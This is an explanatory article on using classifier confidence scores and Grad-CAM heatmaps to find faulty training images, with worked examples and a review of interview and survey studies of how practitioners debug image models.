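# Finding problematic training examples with model confidence scores and class-activation maps

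## Faulty training examples, confidence scores and class-activation maps

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of room. To build one, developers train a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a set of example images, called the training set. Faults in the training set can carry over into the finished classifier. Training sets are often too large to check image by image (ImageNet, a standard one, has about 1.3 million images), so developers use the trained model's outputs to decide where to look. One such output is confidence, the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. Another is the class-activation map, a heatmap laid over the image that scores each region by its supposed importance to the prediction.

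For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners using a scenario in which they had hidden several faults. In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern has collected photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms with a web search engine, varied them by flipping, cropping and changing the brightness, and trained a classifier on them. The intern has since left, and a successor has to judge whether the classifier is fit for use. It confuses kitchens with dining rooms, and vice versa. The only sample kitchen that it gets wrong has stools in it. Televisions appear in every living room and in no other room. The training photographs are sharp and professional, while the users would take theirs at home with ordinary cameras.

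For the kitchen with the stools, the successor can correct the label, remove the picture, change its weight in training, or keep it and collect more like it. Removing the picture helps if it doesn't belong in the dataset, but makes the confusion worse if it is one of the few pictures of kitchens with stools.

### Faults in single images and faults in the collection

| Fault | Example in the room data | Where it sits | A repair that fits |
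|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | A kitchen with the label "dining room" | One image | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous image | An open-plan room with an oven and a dining table | One image | Record both labels, or leave the image out |
| Shortcut | Televisions in living rooms only | The collection | Collect bedrooms with televisions and living rooms without |
| Missing coverage | Hardly any kitchens with stools | The collection | Collect more, or give the few more weight |
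| Mismatch with use | Catalogue photographs in training, users' snapshots later | The collection | Collect images from actual use |

Label errors are the simplest to define, because the image stays the same and only the recorded class is wrong. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, distinguish three patterns: an error may be equally likely to land on any other class, may depend on the true class, or may depend on the individual image as well. The pattern matters because many correct labels contradict scattered errors, whereas a model can learn a consistent error as if it were a rule. Real errors tend to be consistent. For example, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles are labelled "projectile", a broader class.

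That example already borders on ambiguity, since a missile is a projectile. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers hold back for evaluation. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label. The original choice among valid labels often came from the search query that had retrieved the image. The 12% includes images that show no object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes (3.8% of all the images), which relabelling can't fix. These figures don't directly measure errors in the training images. The figure for multiple labels also depends on how hard annotators look, and earlier efforts found between 11% and 22%.

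It makes sense to count ambiguous images separately from errors, because correcting an ambiguous image replaces one arbitrary choice with another. *RePOPE* (2025) makes this distinction in re-annotating a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Among the questions whose recorded answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% had no clear answer. Another option is to use a soft label, which is a probability instead of a yes or no. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) attaches soft labels to corrected objects.

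Some valid images look faulty. Seedat and colleagues distinguish outliers from atypical examples. Outliers fall outside the distribution that the data should come from, such as a photograph of a dog in a set of handwritten digits. Atypical examples are rare but valid, such as an ordinary object seen from an odd angle. Someone building a dataset may want to filter out the outliers and gather more atypical images. An atypical image is often a hard example, meaning that its label is correct but the model struggles with it. An image can also be both hard and mislabeled. EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, gave the right class for 97% of single-label images whose original label was right, but gave the corrected class for only 36% of those whose original label was wrong. Either the mislabeled images are hard for models as well as for annotators, or the model had learned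 similar mistakes from the training labels.

The other three faults don't sit in any one image. Every picture of a living room with a television can have the right label, good focus and a legitimate place in the dataset, and the set can still teach the model that a television means "living room". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, show where a shortcut enters the arithmetic. They split an image into core features, which define the class, and attributes, which merely accompany it, and factor the classifier's output by Bayes' theorem:

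P(class | image) = (fit of the core features) × P(attribute | class, core) / P(attribute | core) × P(class)

This example ignores the core features and assumes five equally common rooms, with a television in every living room and in no other room. Televisions then appear in one image in five, so the middle ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Multiplying by the prior probability of 0.2 gives 1, which means that on this dataset a television is enough to identify a living room with certainty. In homes where televisions are equally common in all rooms, the ratio is 1 and a television carries no information about the room. A single image does not show which of these two cases applies.

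The same formula also accounts for gaps in the training data. A rare class shrinks the last term, a rare attribute shrinks the ratio, and an attribute that never occurs in training leaves the model with nothing to learn from. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that researchers use to study hair-colour classifiers. Very few of the men in it are blond, so models typically learn to use "man" as a sign of "not blond". Yang and colleagues report that the smallest combination of sex and hair colour makes up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

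Mismatch occurs when the training data differs from the inputs a model receives in use. In Camelyon17, a tissue-slide dataset also used in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, so a model that relies on quirks of slide staining may lose accuracy. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document dataset, distinguishes inputs that belong to a known class but come from a new source from inputs that belong to none of the classes. For the room classifier, a user's photo of a dim kitchen could be an example of the first kind, and a photo of a garage an example of the second. The audit also checks for overlap between training and test images, a collection fault that can make a model look better than it is.

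### From raw scores to confidence

For each image the network's last layer produces one raw score per class, also called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here is one image in a three-room version of the classifier:

| | Dining room | Kitchen | Living room |
|---|---|---|---|
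| Raw score z | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| exp(z) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.11 |
| Probability p | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The model predicts "dining room" with a confidence of 0.66. If the recorded label is "kitchen", the self-confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, is 0.24. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the self-confidence, here 1.42. If the label were "dining room", the loss would be 0.42. The margin is the raw score of the recorded label minus the highest raw score among the other classes, here 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. A negative margin means that another class has a higher score than the recorded one.

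For a single image, loss and self-confidence carry the same information. Margin differs because it compares the labeled class only with the highest-scoring other class. If the living-room score rises from 0.1 to 1.9, the margin stays at −1.0 but the self-confidence drops to 0.16. Searching the same dataset for suspicious labels by margin and by self-confidence can therefore produce different lists.

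Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1 produce the same probabilities as the scores in the table. The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the image shows. Given a photograph of a garage, the model still divides all the probability among "kitchen", "dining room" and "living room", possibly with high confidence in one of them, because it has no "none of these" option.

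It also matters whether the model has trained on the image. Training moves each raw score against the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. For softmax, this gradient is the probability vector with 1 subtracted at the recorded label: 0.66 for dining room, −0.76 for kitchen and 0.10 for living room. The next step therefore raises the kitchen score and lowers the other two, whether or not the label is right. After enough passes, a large network can fit a wrong label almost perfectly, and its self-confidence is then too close to 1 to reveal the error. Northcutt and colleagues therefore use out-of-sample predictions, which they get by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train on all but one, and score the part left over.

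One of the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' interviews used the probabilities to judge how serious an error was: "If it's 60% dining room and 39% kitchen, then I say OK." That judgement assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. The usual check is a reliability diagram, described in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). It groups held-out predictions into bins by confidence and shows the accuracy within each bin. In a bin of 200 predictions at about 80% confidence, the model is well calibrated if 160 are right and overconfident if only 130 are. Expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size. The average can hide which bins are poorly calibrated, so *Revisiting the Calibration of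 Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also includes the full diagrams.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) drew wide attention to the problem by showing that newer networks were worse calibrated even though their classification error was lower. It recommended temperature scaling, a simple remedy that divides all the raw scores by one constant. With a constant of 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. The order of the classes does not change, so the prediction is still "dining room", whether or not that is correct.

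Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so the diagram doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence wrong. The diagram also measures accuracy against recorded labels, which can be faulty. A hypothetical model that always named a correct class with full confidence would match at most about 88% of ImageNet's original validation labels, so it would look overconfident.

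### From feature maps to CAM and Grad-CAM

Confidence scores summarise the whole image in a few numbers, while heatmaps use an earlier stage of the network, where the information still has a location. A convolutional network, for years the standard design for image classifiers, slides small filters across the image and then across the output of earlier filters. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs. The grids from the last convolutional layer are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in VGG, a common older network. One map might respond to ovens and another to chair backs, but a map need not correspond to anything with a name.

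Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class-activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particularly simple ending. Such a network adds up each feature map fₖ over all its cells (an operation they call global average pooling), multiplies each total by a learned weight wₖ for the class, and sums the results to get the raw score. Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can also apply the weights first, cell by cell:

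M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

M is the class-activation map. Its cells add up to the class's raw score, apart from a small constant term that the method ignores, so each cell's value is its contribution to that score. The last step enlarges the map to the size of the image.

CAM was meant to locate objects without training on their positions. On ImageNet's localisation test, where a method must name an object and draw a box around it, the best CAM network had an error of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained on human-drawn boxes. This is an impressive result for locating objects, but weaker evidence that CAM shows why a network made its decision, because a test that rewards heat on the object can't reveal when the network relied on the background. To give existing networks the simple ending CAM needs, Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and train the networks again,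 and VGG's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery by taking the weights from gradients. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class and take its raw score y, before softmax. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer. If raising a cell by 0.01 raises the score by 0.006, that cell's gradient is 0.6.
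2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative values with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ), where ReLU(v) is the larger of v and 0.
4. Enlarge L to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, and lay it over the image in colour.

In a network that meets CAM's requirements, the gradient is the same in every cell of a map and equals the learned weight wₖ, so Grad-CAM gives the same result as CAM, except that it removes negative values. In other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a partial linearization. It treats everything above the chosen layer as a weighted sum in which each feature has the same weight wherever it occurs.

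A case with two maps of 2 by 2 cells is small enough to work by hand. The class is "kitchen". Map 1 responds to ovens and map 2 to dining chairs.

```
                Map 1 (ovens)     Map 2 (chairs)
Activations      2.0   0.0         0.0   3.0
                 0.0   1.0         0.0   1.0

Gradients        0.6   0.4        -0.2  -0.6
                 0.4   0.6        -0.4  -0.4

Average             0.5              -0.4
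```

The top left cell gets 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The top right gets −0.4 × 3.0 = −1.2. The bottom left has no activation in either map and gets 0. The bottom right, where an oven and a chair coincide, gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

```
Weighted sum     After ReLU
 1.0  -1.2        1.0   0.0
 0.0   0.1        0.0   0.1
```

The value largest in magnitude in the weighted sum, the −1.2 for the chairs, is missing from the finished heatmap. The corner with strong evidence against "kitchen" therefore looks the same as the corner with no evidence. A viewer who sees a bright oven and a faint patch may conclude that the model has good grounds for "kitchen", although the four cells add up to −0.1. The averaging in step 2 also loses information because it ignores where within a map the score is sensitive, and it can put heat in the wrong place.

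Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values to show only what supports the chosen class. Without this step, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects and located the target less well. The paper also offers a variant that recovers the missing part by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, this variant yields 1.2 in the top right corner and zero elsewhere, so the chairs appear and the oven disappears. For a builder who wants to know why the model labels a kitchen as a dining room, that variant, or an ordinary map for "dining room", is at least as relevant as the map for "kitchen".

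### What the two signals measure

Self-confidence measures how well a trained model's prediction matches an example's recorded label. Concluding from a low score that the label is wrong assumes that the model is right, so Northcutt and colleagues treat low self-confidence only as a heuristic sign of label error. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports experiments in which making correctly labelled examples harder raised their loss and lowered the model's confidence in their labels, as did corrupting labels. Deleting examples based on these scores alone will therefore remove some valid and informative ones.

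Confidence scores can rank the examples that teach a shortcut above those that contradict it. By Yang and colleagues' formula, an attribute that goes with a label raises the model's confidence in that label. The living rooms with televisions, which teach the shortcut, will therefore tend to score well. If the dataset had a few bedrooms with televisions, they would tend to score badly, and a builder who removed the low-scoring images would lose the only ones that contradict the shortcut.

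A Grad-CAM map estimates how much the features in each region support one class's raw score, using the approximation in step 2 and leaving out opposing evidence. Confidence depends on the differences between raw scores, so the two signals can disagree. For example, a table that raises the raw scores for "kitchen" and "dining room" by the same amount may be highlighted on both maps without changing the relative probabilities of the two classes. Selvaraju and colleagues report an extreme case. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog, which they take as a sign of robustness. It also means that a sensible-looking map for a class is no evidence that the model would choose that class.

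A prediction also doesn't necessarily depend on the regions that a class-activation map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images and recorded how the class scores changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the intensity of Grad-CAM's heatmaps was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical order. This was well above the 0.168 of an older gradient method, but still modest.

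Neither confidence scores nor class-activation maps measure whether a training example is faulty. If a map highlights the television in a correctly labelled living room, that suggests the model uses televisions. The successor still has to check whether the prediction would change without the television and whether the training set lacks televisions in other rooms before deciding what to collect, because the map doesn't establish either. Low self-confidence on the kitchen with the stools also calls for a check, starting with whether the picture shows a kitchen.

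## What practitioners do: interviews, a survey and observed debugging sessions

In the room scenario, the successor starts with a test accuracy, a confusion matrix and a few sample images with their labels and predictions. The confusion matrix is a table of how often the model predicted each possible class for each true class, so the successor can quickly see that the classifier mixes up kitchens and dining rooms. Balayn and colleagues gave this material to their 18 participants and asked them to describe aloud how they would decide whether the classifier was ready. All had at least three years' experience in companies or public organisations. Four had built an image model only a few times, seven had less than four years of practice with images, and seven had more.

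Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants described what they would do and commented on past projects, without running code or retraining a model. Their answers are good evidence of the questions practitioners ask and the checks that don't occur to them, but weak evidence of how common any habit is, because the researchers found these 18 people through their own contacts, professional networking sites and earlier participants.

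### From the confusion matrix to the images

Most participants began with the confusion matrix and picked the pair of classes with the most errors. Two experienced participants started with the rarest errors because they thought these showed what is hardest for the model and that solving them might solve the common ones too. Another wanted to see the classes with the best and worst results.

The next step depended on experience. Before looking at the images, experts tried other network designs and training settings, watched how the loss fell during training, and checked whether some classes had far more images than others. "Looking at the images is the last step," one of them said, adding that anyone can guess without looking that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. Less experienced participants turned to the data sooner, partly because they knew less about adjusting the network, and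 some wrongly assumed that better data would fix every failure.

When participants reached the images, they compared those in one cell of the confusion matrix, such as kitchens misclassified as dining rooms, with correctly classified images of the same two classes to see which objects the groups shared. One participant also wanted a random sample of kitchens to judge how varied the class was. At this stage, one participant planned to plot heatmaps for the confused kitchens and dining rooms, expecting them to highlight whatever had misled the model.

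Participants could find the stools this way. They could also find another fault that the researchers had hidden, which was that the living rooms misclassified as bedrooms all contain a sofa that looks like a bed. Participants used such observations to guess what was wrong with the training data. A model that fails on an unusual bed may need more images of unusual beds, and one that relies on tables instead of stoves may have been trained on too many kitchens with tables.

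However, this route starts from errors, so it doesn't lead directly to faults that cause no errors on the test images. If every living room in both the training and test sets has a television, using the television as a shortcut improves the model's test score, and the shortcut can't be seen in the confusion matrix. Participants who did find such faults often found them by accident while examining something else.

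### Four uses of heatmaps

Heatmaps were almost the only explanation method participants mentioned using, though one also used t-SNE, which places similar images close together. Balayn and colleagues discuss saliency maps in general, so their findings aren't specific to Grad-CAM. They identified four uses, and the less experienced participants mentioned only the first.

The first use of class-activation maps is to look for faults in the data. The developer checks which objects the map highlights and whether they should affect the prediction. Participants disagreed on whether anyone can know which objects should matter. One pointed out that the map should highlight a bath in a bathroom and a table in a dining room, but that kitchens can have tables too.

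Experts also judged the shape of the highlighted areas, regardless of which object they covered. One took very small areas as a sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. This rule of thumb came from experience, and the interviews didn't test it. A small area could also mean that the evidence is in one place, for example if the model recognised kitchens by their ovens.

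Some participants used heatmaps only as a final check. After choosing a model, they looked at a few random maps to see whether the highlighted regions made sense and, in some cases, whether the model seemed fair. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as the televisions, could pass this check. A heatmap that highlights a television in a living room looks reasonable unless the viewer knows that televisions appear only in the dataset's living rooms.

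Finally, most participants used heatmaps to show clients or colleagues why a model works. A map can serve this purpose even if it is inaccurate, and a convincing map of a bad model may do harm.

How much weight participants gave the maps depended on the model's accuracy. "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore," one said. A few argued that using irrelevant features is not a fault if the predictions are right, and that testing on images from actual use would expose any that mattered. This is a fair argument when developers can get such images. For the room classifier, they would need photographs that blind people have taken in their homes, and Balayn and colleagues note that privacy rules or contracts can rule out collecting them.

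### Confidence as a measure of seriousness

A few experts, including the participant who accepted a split of 60% dining room to 39% kitchen, used confidence to decide how much an error mattered. This is partly reasonable, since a near tie may mean that the room really is ambiguous. But it requires calibrated confidence scores, and it judges an error by the model's confidence rather than by the effect on the user. A blind user who hears "dining room" gets the same wrong answer at 60% as at 99%, unless the app also reports its uncertainty. Balayn and colleagues call this kind of tolerance questionable when the stakes are high.

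A less experienced participant proposed that if the model predicts "dining room" with only about 60% confidence, and the picture contains metal and black glass, the program should change the answer to "kitchen". Such a rule might correct some outputs, but it would not change the training data.

By the experts' standard, the worst mistakes are confident errors, which the literature also calls unknown unknowns. They are hard to catch once a model is in use, because a confident wrong answer looks like a confident right one. Only six of the 18 participants were concerned about them. Three participants connected them with what the model had learned, or failed to learn, from its data. One of the three wanted to hire crowd workers to look for blind spots because automatic methods seemed unreliable.

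### Hidden faults and untested guesses

Balayn and colleagues distinguish reacting to visible errors from searching for faults that haven't yet caused any. Among participants with medium or high experience, 75% discussed searching for such faults only when the interviewer brought it up. The least experienced didn't imagine such faults existed, even though the scenario included a strong hint of one, the mismatch between web pictures and the users' own. Two highly experienced participants worried that pictures from homes might be darker or otherwise different. Several others dismissed the problem, saying they would try to get representative training data anyway.

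The 75% shows that many participants knew about hidden faults but didn't think of them unprompted. An interview can't establish whether they also forget them at work, where a project lasts for months and colleagues may mention them. Still, a checklist would take little effort and might help, because a question from the interviewer was often enough to remind participants.

Participants rarely tested their guesses, and only three described a way to check a suspected cause before acting on it. One suspected that the model relied on white surfaces to recognise kitchens, and would mask everything that wasn't white to see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. If it did, the training set might need more kitchens in other colours. This test uses both signals, the images or heatmaps to suggest a cause and the change in probability to check it.

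The others would make a repair, retrain the model and see whether the score improved. This takes longer, and a better score doesn't show that the guess was right, because adding images of varied kitchens might help even if stools had nothing to do with the original error.

Participants suggested a wide range of repairs, such as flipping and rotating images, masking cats if cats appeared only in dining rooms, and leaving extreme cases to human annotators. Some suggestions could make the data worse. One participant considered labelling some dining rooms "kitchen" to even out the classes, which would deliberately create label errors. Another would give more weight to training images the model gets wrong, which would also give more weight to any mislabelled images among them.

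### Observed sessions with planted faults

In an earlier study, the same group watched people look for faults in a working model. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on ten bird species, choosing the training images so that it would learn the wrong things. They also mention preparatory interviews about a room classifier, which closely resemble those published in 2023. If they are the same interviews, the habits described above date from before the spring of 2022.

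The planted faults differed in whether they led to visible errors and in whether they involved a feature unrelated to the species or a real but incomplete one.

| | Causes wrong predictions | Predictions still right |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature | A cactus identifies the gila woodpecker, but some test images have no cactus | Water identifies the hooded merganser |
| Incomplete feature | Red identifies the pine grosbeak, but the females are yellow | Green alone identifies the monk parakeet |

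Eighteen people with experience in machine learning each spent an hour with the model. Six had built at most one image model. They used an interactive tool that offered much more than a heatmap. Clicking a cell of the confusion matrix brought up four columns of images for two species, A and B: A correctly recognised, A mistaken for B, B mistaken for A, and B correctly recognised. Each image had a heatmap from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient-based maps over several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad is not a class-activation method, so the results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy.

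The tool also listed features in words. Crowd workers had described what the heatmaps highlighted, and a program had calculated how often each description occurred with each predicted species. A participant could see, for example, how often "cactus" appeared when the model predicted a gila woodpecker. A separate page listed the features an expert would use to recognise each bird.

About two thirds of the participants found faults. The researchers gave one point for a fault with a suitable repair and half a point for a well-described fault without one. The average score was 3.5, and the highest among experienced participants was 7. In one case, the model had mistaken an American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak. Participants worked out from the word lists that it generally relied on red to recognise grosbeaks, and the photograph showed that the lighting had made this goldfinch look reddish. Five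 participants proposed splitting classes, for instance into male and female grosbeaks, so that the model would no longer have to learn one rule for both red and yellow birds.

These results show that people can use such displays to identify plausible faults in the data, but no comparison group worked without the heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed. The researchers also helped participants by discussing four particular failures with everyone after they had explored freely, and participants thought of the faults that had no visible errors only when nudged. Nobody carried out a repair and retrained the model, so a point for a "suitable repair" reflects the researchers' judgement of an untested idea.

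The average may also overstate how well the participants did. The paper's charts exclude three highly experienced people who found fewer than two faults each, because their way of working didn't fit the tool. One of them was interested only in confident errors, which the tool didn't cover. If the 3.5 also excludes these three, the average for all 18 was about 3.

### How people misread the displays

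Some participants assumed that the heatmap of a correct prediction highlights features that ought to matter. This is unsafe because the heatmap of a correctly classified gila woodpecker may highlight the planted cactus, and a viewer who trusts correct predictions will accept the cactus as a sign of the species. The same participants then dismissed the features used in wrong predictions as irrelevant, although a model can use the right part of a bird and still get the species wrong. A warning from the researchers was enough to make them reconsider.

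Others saw the heatmap highlight a feature in two or three images, assumed the model generally relied on it, and proposed a fix without checking further. They said the word lists, which cover many images, could have prevented this mistake. But the lists could also mislead, because a striking feature near the top sometimes came from only a handful of images.

One participant decided early that the model was biased towards colour for most species. This was partly true, and pictures of other birds seemed to confirm it, so the participant did not work out which colours misled the model about which species or look for other faults. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief one already holds.

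Few participants questioned the displays. Two asked how the tool computed its heatmaps, and none considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise. Four had doubts about the word lists, in part because a description such as "cactus" doesn't show whether the model responds to the colour, the texture or the shape. Participants also left some useful information unread. Two correctly worked out that the model was missing the difference in body colour between two woodpeckers, but never opened the expert page on grosbeaks, where they would have learned that the females are yellow.

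The model had mistaken a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both highly experienced, could suggest a plausible cause. The others said they had no similar errors to compare it with.

### What developers want to see of the training data

A heatmap marks part of an image, but the developer has to guess which training examples taught the model to use that part. Training data attribution tries to identify those examples by scoring each training example for its effect on the model's behaviour. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram et al., 2024) examines what people would want from such scores. The researchers interviewed ten people between June and September 2023 and surveyed 31 others a year later.

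The ten interviewees worked in fields that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as health care. Six built models and four used them. The developers mostly used standard off-the-shelf networks and focused on the data, which they saw as the usual cause of failures. Even so, none of the ten had heard of training data attribution, and seven rarely or never used explanation methods. The other three relied on ready-made explanation software.

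One interviewee had used heatmaps on lung scans and found that they left out the most important part. When a heatmap highlighted the lower lungs and the model predicted atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the interviewee said, "I still don't know why this is atelectasis but not pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). A Grad-CAM map for one class would also not explain why the model chose that class over another.

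Another interviewee, who worked on self-driving vehicles, pointed out that training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. A small improvement after a single retraining may therefore be luck, which is a problem for every interviewee who planned to make a repair and see whether the score went up.

The survey took place between June and August 2024. Each participant saw one mistake by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, and adjusted a mock debugging tool until it showed the most useful training examples. They could define an example's importance as the effect of removing it, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight. They could measure that effect by the loss or by a probability, and ask for one to ten examples.

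| Setting | Choice | Birds | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Remove | 33% | 42% |
| | Change the label | 30% | 16% |
| | Give more weight | 37% | 42% |
| Measure | Loss | 60% | 35% |
| | Probability of the true class | 30% | 23% |
| | Probability of the predicted class | 10% | 42% |
| Number of examples | 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| | 3 to 9 | 33% | 39% |
| | 10 | 67% | 61% |

No action was a clear favourite. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the written answers that people chose an action based on what they thought had caused the error. Those who thought the training images lacked variety wanted to collect or generate more, while those who suspected bad examples wanted to remove them. This is reasonable, but it means that choosing a tool setting can involve assuming a diagnosis that nobody has tested.

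Participants disagreed about measures, but the choice may matter little for which training examples a tool puts first. For a single misclassified bird, the usual loss and the probability of the true class carry the same information, so ranking the training examples by their effect on either gives the same order. The credit task has only two classes, so the probability of the wrong prediction is one minus the probability of the true class, and all three measures should give the same order. The participants' preferences were about how to read the numbers. Those who liked the loss said that it takes all the classes into account, while others found probabilities easier to understand.

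Nguyen and colleagues report no statistically significant preference for any measure. That seems too cautious for the bird results. The percentages correspond to 18, 9 and 3 people out of 30, and a chi-squared test against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.003, before any correction for multiple tests. Either way, the sample is small and self-selected, so the result is weak evidence about developers in general.

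The preference for groups is much clearer. Nobody asked for fewer than three examples, and almost two thirds of the answers were for ten, the maximum, so some participants might have wanted more. Participants explained that a group gives an overview of the error and lets them check a theory, but it has to be small enough to look through. This fits the bird sessions, where people drew false conclusions from a few images and didn't know what to make of a single unusual error.

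Participants also wanted assurance that fixing one error wouldn't disrupt the rest of the model. Some wanted to group similar test errors before tracing any of them, since one mistake may be a sign of a wider problem. Research on training data attribution has mostly studied the narrower question of how removing one training example affects the loss on one test example, a combination that no one in the survey chose.

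These answers come from a mock-up, and what people want from an unfamiliar tool may change once they have used it on their own data. Some participants also tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest predicted gain in performance. Their answers show which setting had the best predicted result on that one error, and may not reflect a general preference.

### Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026

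Newer publications may describe older habits. The interviews about text models in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), for example, took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Debugging tools have also changed. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) describes sessions in which novices could ask ChatGPT for help with faulty machine-learning code. Two of the three planted problems concerned data: a split into training and test sets without shuffling, and a class with too few examples. The researchers then tested each participant's corrected code on held-out data, a check that the bird sessions lacked.

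The most recent survey suggests that people still use explanations without a reliable way to check them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on a recent project. Just over half had wanted to debug a model. About 71% had used feature attribution, which includes heatmaps, and between them they named 16 techniques. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (53%), followed by its popularity (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method.

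When asked how they had checked their explanations, 44% said they had compared them with expert knowledge. This can expose an absurd explanation, but a map that highlights the object an expert expects will pass whether or not the prediction depends on that object. The final look at a handful of heatmaps has the same weakness. Almost a quarter either hadn't checked whether the explanation matched the model's behaviour or had assumed that it did. And 44% said one of their difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

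More than three quarters still said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. The survey also can't show how many developers do without explanation methods, as most of Nguyen and colleagues' interviewees did, because everyone surveyed had used them.

None of these studies gives a dependable figure for how common a habit is. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026), based on interviews with nine people who work with data-heavy programs, explicitly aims for patterns across fields "rather than prevalence estimation". The agreement between studies still has some value because the groups of participants differ in country, field and experience. But all the studies rely on volunteers, who may think about debugging more than their colleagues do.

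People's satisfaction with explanations is also a poor guide to whether they find faults. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, planted two faults in a table of Californian house prices and gave 21 people explanations from LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-attribution tools. One fault replaced the income figures in a quarter of the records for expensive houses. The other swapped the names of the longitude and number-of-households columns, which made latitude seem very important to the price and longitude seem to hardly matter. Participants found the explanations plausible and felt they understood the model, but only two detected a fault with SHAP and only one with LIME.

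That is far below the success rate in the bird sessions, though the two studies differ in many ways. Weber's participants, two thirds of them computer science students, worked alone on an online questionnaire about tabular data, using tools not designed for debugging. Weber suspects that explanations mainly help experienced people confirm hunches they already have. In the bird sessions, the researchers' questions could have prompted those hunches.

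## How confidence is turned into a list of suspect examples

The people in the interviews and observed sessions mostly worked backwards from errors on test images. Confidence scores also allow a direct search of the training set. The simplest way is to run the finished model on its own training images, sort them by loss or self-confidence (the order is the same), and inspect the images with the highest loss. This needs no extra training, and one person can check the top few hundred images even in a very large dataset. But it only works if the model still gives wrong labels low confidence, and a large, fully trained network often doesn't.

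### How networks memorise wrong labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them with the usual settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, Inception matched 95.2% of the random labels. Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so the network must have memorised which label went with which picture.

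Most labels in a real dataset are right, so the runs in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some labels are closer to what a model builder faces. The networks still fit every training label, whatever share was wrong. When a model fits every label, mislabelled images no longer stand out. Zhang and colleagues' result has held up, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle for learning theory.

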